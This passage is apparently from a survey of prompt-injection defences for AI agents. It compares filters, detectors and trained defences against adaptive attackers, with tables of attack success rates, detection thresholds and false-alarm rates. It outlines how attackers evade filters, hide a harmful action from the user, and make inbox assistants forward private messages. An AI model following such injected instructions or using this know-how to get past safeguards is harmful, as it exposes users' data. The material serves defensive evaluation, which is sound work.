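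A weak attacker can make a defence look strong. Hofer and colleagues built gradient attacks on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on larger systems. The attacks worked on between about a fifth and a third of attempts against bigger Qwen models, but on fewer than 2% against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They transferred poorly to those two models, but GPT-5 could still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks on robust models tended to work on weaker ones but not the reverse. Models used to write attacks also sometimes refuse to help, and in a few cases Hofer and colleagues' attacker wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

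The 9.7% figure for Fable 5 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged on Fable 5. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks, the rate rose to 86.9% and the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. In the first test, the product's cybersecurity classifier also sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 99% of the valid responses, so the 9.7% mostly measured Opus 4.8. Anthropic also disclosed that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering.

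### How much a real attacker can do

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a lot of computing power and, for some tests, full knowledge of the defence. This follows the principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They test whether a defence can be broken at all, and leave the question of how much effort that takes to later research. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that encryption does.

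Anthropic also uses adaptive tests, but calls their assumptions "deliberately permissive". Its attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test and get many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and each attempt increases their risk of being noticed. *AgentDojo* suggests that limiting the length or format of injections would better represent realistic attackers.

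Some evidence supports this objection. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, whereas the stranger in the inbox example would see only whether the private messages arrived. Jain and colleagues' result for an attacker with no record of earlier attempts suggests that losing such feedback can matter a great deal. When they also let the defending model remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

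An attacker doesn't necessarily need to know the victim's exact set-up. CAISI's attacks worked in environments they weren't designed for. Hofer and colleagues' universal attack succeeded in 30% of the scenarios with GPT-5, although it failed completely in the travel environment, which they hadn't used to prepare it. An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes, and no single recipient would see a suspicious number of failures.

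The value of noticing failed attempts can be estimated. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed when the defender catches no failed attempts. If the defender catches one failed attempt in a hundred, the attacker succeeds before being caught 38% of the time. If the defender catches one in ten, that falls to 6%.

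Detection matters less when an attacker knows which model the victim uses and can practise on it privately, because the attacker could make most of the mistakes where the victim can't see them. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, and in 12% against the other two models.

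## What happened to published filters when attackers adapted

Adaptive attackers have beaten nearly every published filter that researchers have tested against them. Their success rates vary widely because both the filters and the tests differ.

### Search attacks on text classifiers and MELON

Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack on four text classifiers and on MELON. They used their 80 AgentDojo cases, but fewer for Protect AI's detector because it made some of the malicious tasks impossible. The attacker could try up to 800 texts per case, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against the classifiers, the attacker also saw the filter's score and verdict after each attempt.

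The table shows the results when the agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. The median covers only the cases where the search eventually succeeded. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median attempts needed | User tasks completed |
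|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PromptGuard stopped very few of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent (first row), while PIGuard stopped more than a quarter of them. Results were similar on the three other models in the study. PromptGuard never lowered the attack success rate by more than six percentage points, and PIGuard cut it by 29% to 39%.

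PIGuard did better, but the agent completed only 38 of the 97 user tasks with it, compared with 72 without any filter. A filter that blocks so much ordinary work will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep even this small advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

Only some of these filters had looked strong in the static test. PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed template completely but failed against the search. PromptGuard and Model Armor had barely reduced the template's success. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the template never worked, even without a filter, so the static test could not distinguish between the filters. The search succeeded in 75% of cases on that model with no filter and in between 49% and 81% with one. The 81% was for Protect AI's detector, but results vary a lot between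 runs of the search, so the filter probably didn't help the attacker.

The filters did make the attacker work harder. On Gemini, they raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 20 and 46. The extra attempts matter most when the attacker can't practise in private.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge, because some injections happened to cause the malicious action in the normal run but not in MELON's second run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. The 89% for Gemini in the table probably comes from the informed attacker too, since the study's full results list the 95% figure for Llama.

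Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel differently, without an agent or tools. They asked a model to classify texts, for example by sentiment. The injection had to make the model perform a different classification while DataSentinel's detector still repeated its secret code. An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning got past the detector every time, and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

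Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They tested eight defences for agents and got past all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### Attacks by people and by several models

Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest with 40 challenges, and participants beat every one. Participants didn't know whether a challenge had a defence. Each defended challenge had an undefended counterpart with the same task, which should make it possible to measure what the defence added.

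MELON seems to have helped, since the share of successful submissions was lower with it for five of the six models tested, in one case falling from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share was higher for five of the six models, and on one version of Gemini it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The participants probably behaved differently in the two challenges, as PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people had a reason to keep submitting variations after they had won, which raises the success rate. The contest is therefore good evidence that people can beat these defences, but weak evidence of how much each one slows them down.

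In a benchmark presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Jain and colleagues tested models without a separate filter, so their results are only indirect evidence about filters. Attackers rarely succeeded on the first turn but did much better when they could continue for more turns.

In the same benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses. Attack success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower overall rate than GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%, according to the conference abstract), but in one scenario attackers beat Opus in 60% of contests and GPT-5.4 in 7%. The sample for that scenario was small, with attackers winning about nine of fifteen contests against Opus and one of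 fifteen against GPT-5.4.

### A challenge where filters stopped most working attacks

*LLMail-Inject* is the best evidence that filters can stop attacks by people who know about them. Its organisers told participants which defence protected each level and how it worked, and didn't penalise failed attempts. After each submission, participants learned which steps had succeeded, such as evading the filter or triggering the email tool. They couldn't see the assistant's reply or the exact name of the tool.

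In the first phase, 292 teams made about 371,000 submissions. About 41,000 of them made the assistant call its email tool, and the filters flagged roughly 34,000 of these, or 83%. The rate was probably somewhat higher on levels that had a filter, because the only defence on some levels marks outside text as data and flags nothing. Fewer than 1% of all submissions evaded detection and sent the right content to the right address.

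Evading the filter also seems to have made the attacks weaker. Flagged submissions triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged ones. An attacker has to write text that gets past the filter and still makes the model call the tool, and most attempts did at most one of these.

Counting teams instead of submissions makes the filters look much weaker. In one level, which resembled the inbox example, the attacker had to make the assistant find a confidential figure in another email and send it out. The table shows how many of the teams that attempted this level with GPT-4o-mini eventually solved it. It also shows the average number of submissions successful teams made before their first success, across all levels and both models.

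| Defence | Teams that solved this level | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker probe | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported |

The averages vary greatly between teams and leave out teams that never succeeded, but the judge still performed better than the text classifier on both measures. A filter can block most attempts even when most teams that keep trying eventually get past it.

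The second phase produced the strongest result for the defenders. The organisers improved the filters, added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases, and reopened the challenge for five weeks. Nobody solved the levels where GPT-4o-mini had all the defences at once. The organisers can't tell which changes mattered because they made six together. The combination may also be too strict for a real assistant, since the first-phase filters together had already flagged 10% of real emails.

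Attackers also had time to adapt their attacks in the second phase. When the organisers later ran the original text classifier on attacks that had triggered the email tool, it caught 60% of those from the first phase and 43% of those from the second. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%.

### Three results for DataFilter

Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter, their rewriting filter, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on average across three benchmarks. They then wrote attacks by hand that addressed DataFilter directly and tried to get it to keep the injection. These succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases.

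The hand-written attacks were a fairly easy test. Wang and colleagues wrote them with DataFilter in mind, but picked one at random for each case and didn't revise it after a failure. With no filter on AgentDojo, the hand-written attack succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary template it was based on. The changes meant to fool DataFilter had apparently made the attack less effective against the agent.

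The third test used the search attack from Nasr and colleagues, and one of that study's lead authors supplied the results. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases with DataFilter and 93% with PromptArmor, a rival defence that uses another model to find injections and then deletes them. Wang and colleagues say that DataFilter can't withstand strong attacks of this kind, and call the attacker's knowledge of the defence unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

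The figures for the undefended agent and for PromptGuard match those for Gemini in Nasr and colleagues' study, so DataFilter can be added to that comparison. PIGuard let fewer attacks through, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 76% with DataFilter. DataFilter looks like the better choice for somebody who needs a working assistant, although neither filter offers much protection against this attacker.

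### Checking replies for fixed secrets

One kind of filter stopped every attack it faced in an adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared nine defense configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

The target was a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's own safety filters turned off. Its instructions contained three secrets, including an authentication token. Another Gemini-based system played a user trying to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, building on the ones that came closest to succeeding.

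One configuration screened the user's messages, first with fixed patterns and then with a language-model classifier. It had a near-complete leak in round 39, after at most 390 attacks. Four configurations that relied on instructions to the chatbot lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. None of these defences had failed that badly by round 25, so a test that short would have made them all look much safer.

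The successful defence checked the chatbot's replies instead. Ordinary code blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions, including the secrets. Deep and colleagues tested this check in six runs of 500 rounds, three by itself and three alongside the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

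That zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring software, much like the filter, looked for leaks by searching the reply for exact text. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, both could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result shows, as one would expect, that the filter reliably blocks exact copies.

They also tested all the other defences together, without the output check. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst scored 0.1 on a scale where each exposed secret adds 0.3, so no secret leaked word for word in this test either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that only the output check could protect the secrets.

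The task was also narrow, because the defender knew the secrets in advance and there was never a good reason to reveal them. In the inbox example, the private messages change every day, and the user may well want to send some of them. Code that searches for known strings can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. It could still stop an agent from sending a fixed password if it checked tool calls as well as replies.

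### Training a model to check its own actions

Adaptive attacks succeed much less often against a defence called RETA than against the filters above. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the agent's own model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request, so RETA is not a filter. They developed RETA and ran the tests themselves.

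RETA was tested on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, against six kinds of adaptive attack. On average, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% for the undefended models. The highest success rate against RETA was 7.5%, for a search attack modelled on Nasr and colleagues' method. When not under attack, the Qwen agent completed about as many user tasks with RETA as without it (60.8% against 61.9%), but took roughly two to three times as long.

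Each model had only 40 cases, so 7.5% means three successes, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

The attackers also seem to have been fairly weak. He and colleagues chose cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. An attacker who started with those fixed attacks should have succeeded in nearly all of these cases, but the search succeeded in only 57.5% on undefended Qwen and 35% on undefended Llama. It had 200 attempts per case, a quarter of the limit in Nasr and colleagues' study. It received a generic description of the target that didn't explain how RETA works, although He and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows the technical details.

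He and colleagues ran the same attacks on several filters, which provides a useful second test of them. This table gives results for Qwen.

| Defence | Average over six adaptive attacks | Search attack only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | 27.9% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The three text-based detectors made little or no difference, even against these weaker attackers. MELON helped on Qwen but not on Llama, where its average was 14.6%, about the same as with no defence. RETA did clearly better than all the filters on Qwen under identical conditions, which is stronger evidence for it than the low rates. RETA still needs an independent test with a larger attack budget and an attacker who knows how it works.

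He and colleagues also report that success rates rise sharply from static to adaptive attacks, but this comparison is less reliable. They measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on the 40 they had chosen for being vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

### Which results can be compared

Two success rates are comparable when the cases, the agent's model, the attacker's budget and the feedback the attacker gets are the same. These conditions are largely the same for the filters within each table above, and for DataFilter and PromptArmor when added to the results for Gemini. The exceptions are in the first table, where Protect AI's detector faced fewer cases than the others and the attacker probably knew MELON's design. Conditions are rarely the same between studies, and their success rates measure different things.

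| Test | What the success rate counts | What the attacker could see |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Cases broken within 800 attempts | The agent's output, plus the score and verdict of text classifiers |
| Nasr and colleagues, contest | Successful submissions | The agent's reasoning and tool calls |
| *LLMail-Inject* | Successful submissions, or teams that solved a level | Which steps of the attack had worked |
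| Jain and colleagues | Contests won within fifteen rounds | The model's earlier responses |
| Deep and colleagues | Rounds or attacks that leaked text | The chatbot's replies |
| He and colleagues, search | Cases broken within 200 attempts | The agent's messages and tool calls, but no filter scores |

RETA's 7.5% and DataFilter's 83% aren't directly comparable, because the agents used different models and DataFilter faced a much stronger attacker. The figure of under 1% in *LLMail-Inject* is consistent with the 90% and above in Nasr and colleagues' study, because the first counts single submissions and the second counts cases where the attacker had hundreds of attempts.

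Even the ranking of two defences can differ between studies. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded less often against PIGuard (71% on Gemini) than against MELON (89%), while He and colleagues' search succeeded more often against PIGuard (50% on Qwen) than against MELON (30%). The attacker's knowledge of MELON's design may explain part of the reversal.

Static tests differ just as much in difficulty. AgentDojo's fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but when *LLMail-Inject* replayed its participants' attacks on the same model without revising them, 47% succeeded. A fixed list of attacks that people developed against real defences is a much harder test than a template, though it can't adapt to the filter being tested.

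## Why filters miss attacks and block harmless text

Filters also miss attacks that nobody has adapted to evade them, and they block text that contains no attack. Some of these errors come from the filter's training examples or its threshold. Others occur because the filter doesn't receive the information it needs to judge correctly.

### Attacks that read like ordinary business text

Injections are easiest to detect when they openly tell the model to discard its earlier instructions. Munirathinam tested his detection tool's pattern-matching rules on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that were not used to design the rules. The rules caught about 92% of the explicit overrides, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections without such wording.

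He also tried the tool on 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained a paraphrased injection. One detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had scored perfectly on an earlier synthetic test but caught none of the 30. A combination of three detectors caught 22 and, judging by its reported scores, also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The test is small, but it shows how much results can depend on the documents around the attack.

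A filter sometimes can't distinguish an attack from a harmless request by wording alone. Suppose 1,000 emails ask an assistant to forward a document to an outside address, and ten of them are attacks worded just like the rest. A filter that uses only the wording must either pass them all and miss ten attacks, or flag them all and raise 990 false alarms. A different threshold or a larger model wouldn't help, because the attacks differ from the other emails only in what the user wanted.

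In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) count a text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whatever its wording. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the buyer would have been the right source, and a false answer would have been misinformation rather than an injection.

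They built 90 cases of this kind and tested five models. One defence uses a language model to find and remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. It cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4% for attacks that directly stated a new goal, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for attacks that misstated the current facts, and from 12.4% to 9.5% for attacks that wrongly explained a figure the agent had seen. The defence had access to the user's request, but a false claim about a refund doesn't look like an instruction that conflicts with it.

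Checking the agent's actions has a similar weakness. A defence that applied rules to each tool call only reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, so the call used an expected tool and only the amount was wrong.

### Text unlike the training data

A filter can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three classifiers on about 27,000 prompts and tested them on specialist text. The table shows the results for DistilBERT, a small language model, and for a simpler classifier that adds up weights for single words and word pairs. Each kind of text had 250 attacks and 250 harmless examples.

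| Kind of text | DistilBERT: attacks caught | DistilBERT: harmless text flagged | Word weights: attacks caught | Word weights: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks that used programming vocabulary, and both classifiers flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal text. A single average would hide these opposite problems. DistilBERT's figure for legal text is imprecise because it varied widely across five training runs.

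Formatting can also make a filter more likely to flag harmless text. Shire and Kim's strongest classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, flagged only 1.2% of harmless text that resembled its training data, but 38% of the harmless prompts in a stress test about security and AI. When they reformatted some of these prompts, it flagged 72% with the prompts wrapped in JSON, a format that tools often use for their results, and 92% with a prefix resembling a system instruction. The 92% isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic, because the prompts were already difficult and nobody independently checked that the prefix left every one clearly harmless.

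These errors probably occur because the filters rely on shortcuts, as Li and Liu found in other classifiers, though here the shortcuts involve formats as well as words. The word-weight model treated "tool", "internal" and "system" as some of the strongest signs of an injection, but these words are also common in legitimate discussions of software. A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850. Shire and Kim could inspect the weights only in this simple model, but the other two models' errors fit the same explanation.

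Filters can be more likely to block harmless text when it contains several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The Granite guardrail flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Another filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so this kind of over-blocking isn't inevitable. However, a filter that never flags anything would also get a perfect score on this test.

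The most relevant test for agents runs detectors on the results that tools actually return. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) collected such results by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Every result was harmless, because no attacker had touched the data and no language model took part. Liu then ran fifteen detectors on the results.

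Protect AI's second-version classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's results and gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a one-line confirmation that a password had been updated. Blocking every result PIGuard flagged would interrupt 60% of the tasks, which helps explain why the agent completed so few tasks with PIGuard in Nasr and colleagues' study. Some detectors flagged far fewer results, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none in either benchmark.

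Detection depended just as much on the test. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on each test, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA barely predicted their ranking on AgentDojo, so a developer who chose a filter by its BIPIA score could end up with one of the worst for an agent.

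A filter can also miss an attack because it processes the same characters differently from the model it guards. Shire and Kim's two neural classifiers caught about 99% of attacks with altered characters, but their training data included the same kinds of alteration, so the result is little evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

### Confident mistakes and misplaced thresholds

A text with a low score isn't necessarily safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts typed directly into an application, then kept it for other kinds of attack. This imitates a developer who adjusts a filter once and then uses it on emails and documents.

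The missed attacks nearly all had scores close to zero. Biswas measures this with a severity score, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the filter's estimated probability of an attack. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. This is partly expected, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and an attack had to score below the threshold to be missed. But the misses averaged even lower, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Sending uncertain cases to a person for review would therefore catch few of them, because their scores don't appear uncertain.

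Calibration error, a common check on a filter's confidence, can be low even when the filter misses attacks. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the texts it scores at 0.1 are attacks. In one test of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of only 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Even an error of 0.907 on every attack adds only about 0.907 × 60/838, or 0.065, to the average. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, missed attacks would barely affect the average.

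Biswas then asked whether a better threshold would help. The table covers 150 injections that contained nothing harmful but tried to change how a model answered, for example by making it reply in another language. The last row is for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that Biswas used as a judge.

| Filter | AUC | Harmless documents flagged at original threshold | Attacks missed at original threshold | Attacks missed after resetting to 1% false alarms |
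|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | not reported |

The three classifiers can't separate these attacks from harmless documents. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and Protect AI's classifier fell below that, so it tended to score harmless documents higher than attacks. Raising its threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss almost every attack, and lowering it would block even more harmless documents. A developer would need to retrain such a filter or give it different information.

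The judge usually scored attacks above harmless documents, but the threshold set on the direct prompts was too high for these documents. At that threshold, the judge flagged only one harmless document in a thousand, so a developer could lower it to catch more attacks without retraining. The new threshold could be set using harmless documents of the kind the filter will see.

Biswas attributes the judge's failure entirely to calibration, which may be too optimistic. An AUC of 0.909 doesn't show how many attacks the judge would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. When Liu used the same judge model and chose the threshold on the test data, it caught only 14.9% of BIPIA's attacks at that rate. Liu gave the judge different instructions and selected different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that moving the threshold may recover only part of the loss.

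False alarms can have the same two causes. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier scored about a third of the harmless prompts in their stress test above 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold wouldn't release them. They tried every threshold for their three classifiers, and none kept good overall accuracy on ordinary test data while flagging at most 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average rate they could reach was about 23%.

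Biswas also investigated why the classifiers miss injections in documents. Protect AI's classifier gave harmless-sounding injected instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own, but 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length didn't have this effect, so the coherent text around the instruction seems to have lowered the score. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in both cases. It appears to react mainly to harmful content, which they didn't contain.

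The attacks that the two larger classifiers missed succeeded about 40% of the time against an unprotected Qwen model, a rate similar to that of the attacks they caught. In *LLMail-Inject*, however, evading the filters seemed to weaken the attacks. Participants there wrote their attacks to evade the filters, while Biswas used a fixed set of attacks.

### Good averages, poor detection

The first PromptGuard showed that a high AUC can go with poor detection. This can happen because the AUC also equals the share of attacks caught, averaged over every possible false-positive rate from 0% to 100%:

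AUC = ∫₀¹ t(f) df

Here *t(f)* is the share of attacks that the filter catches when its false-positive rate is *f*. False-positive rates below 1% matter most when attacks are rare, but they get only a hundredth of the weight in this average. A filter that caught no attacks at false-positive rates below 1% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that a classifier can score well overall but miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. They trained several classifiers on 694 prompts and tested them on other collections, one of which mixed 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts from NotInject. On that test, a simple word-weight classifier had an AUC of 0.923 and the best overall accuracy, but caught only 23% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. DeBERTa had a lower AUC, 0.878,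 and caught 35%, although its results varied greatly between training runs.

LLM Guard, an existing product that uses Protect AI's classifier, did worse on the same test. It caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a more conventional set of injections, it caught 33% of the attacks while blocking 5% of harmless prompts, which was still the best result among the models compared. Akinrele and Gowda trained their own classifiers on so little data that the results don't show how good such models can get.

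They suggest that poor calibration explains much of the gap, but didn't test this. It can't explain these figures, because they chose each threshold on the test data to give exactly the stated false-positive rate. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would leave the same texts above the threshold, so the problem must be the order. With 339 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows only three false alarms. If four harmless prompts score higher than most attacks, the filter has to miss most attacks to stay within the limit.

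### What better training could repair

Better training examples can remove some of the shortcuts that filters learn. If every injection in the training data comes at the end of a document, a classifier may learn to check only there. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presents a dataset with both harmless and malicious instructions inside the quoted document and after it. Based on the published counts, a rule that labeled every instruction inside the document malicious and every other one harmless would be right only 54% of the time. The harmless examples include instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to correct a due date, which an email filter needs to let through.

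Training a filter on harmless prompts with suspicious vocabulary helps only if those prompts resemble the text the filter will process. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts to their DeBERTa classifier's training data. Its false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar, specially written prompts, but stayed at 31% on security-related prompts from public collections. For the public prompts, varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which might work better.

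Liu's results support training filters on realistic material. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu later placed in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of those 53 and 56% of the ones that weren't in its training data. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling an agent's inputs, caught 82% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 38% on BIPIA. All these attacks were fixed rather than adaptive.

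The same words can be harmless in one task and hostile in another, and training can't teach a filter to tell which without the user's request. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) observes that most earlier methods for finding malicious sentences judged each sentence in isolation, and proposes a classifier that also reads the user's request. *AlignSentinel* (2026) replaces the usual two labels with three: text without instructions, text whose instructions fit the task, and text whose instructions conflict with it. In the inbox example, a colleague's request to forward a file could then be labeled as an instruction but not an attack. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a language-model judge a similar rule that harmless instructions required by the task are not injections.

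Simply adding the user's request to a filter's input may not help. Liu tried this with Sheltron, a detector that can accept a user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe that use. Its false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose from 11% to 26%, and the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20% to 9%. Two general-purpose judges that received the request caught 54% to 78% of attacks in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detector. The filter needs training or clear instructions on how the request bears on the text.

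In the refund case, the filter must also know which source may decide the amount. The users in Zhang and colleagues' paper specify this in their requests, but people who ask for an inbox summary rarely say which sender to trust on which subject. Zhang and colleagues propose that filters check whether a source has authority over the decision it would influence, and that checks on tool calls accept each important value, such as an amount or a recipient, only from a source entitled to set it.

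## What filters add in products now in use

Companies that sell agents use filters and also train the model to ignore injected instructions, so a product's low attack success rate may owe little to its filters. To measure what the filters add, a tester has to run the same attacks on the same model with and without them. Anthropic has published several such tests of its Claude models. A large public competition gives a rough baseline for how often models follow injected instructions.

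### A competition with a concealment rule

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight models (which anyone can download), including Meta's SecAlign-70B, generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models.

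Participants worked on 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or finance in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or a file, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action.

In most scenarios, an attack also failed if the agent's final answer revealed the injection or the harmful action. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a judge then scored the answer. Seven scenarios used only the software check.

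The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test on the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed, which, given its published rate, implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attack that fails the concealment test can still do damage. In the inbox example, if the summary reveals that the assistant forwarded private messages, the user finds out only after they have been sent.

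Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

Many of the successful attacks were similar. One group of 63 used the same template with small changes in wording, and that template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A filter could probably learn to recognise it, at least until attackers reworded it. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 were a more serious problem, because they worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

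Participants knew more than a stranger sending an email would. They could see the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't study multi-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

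### Coding agents with and without probes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains the clearest measurement of what a filter adds. A system card describes how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic ran its tests with and without the probes that scan tool results.

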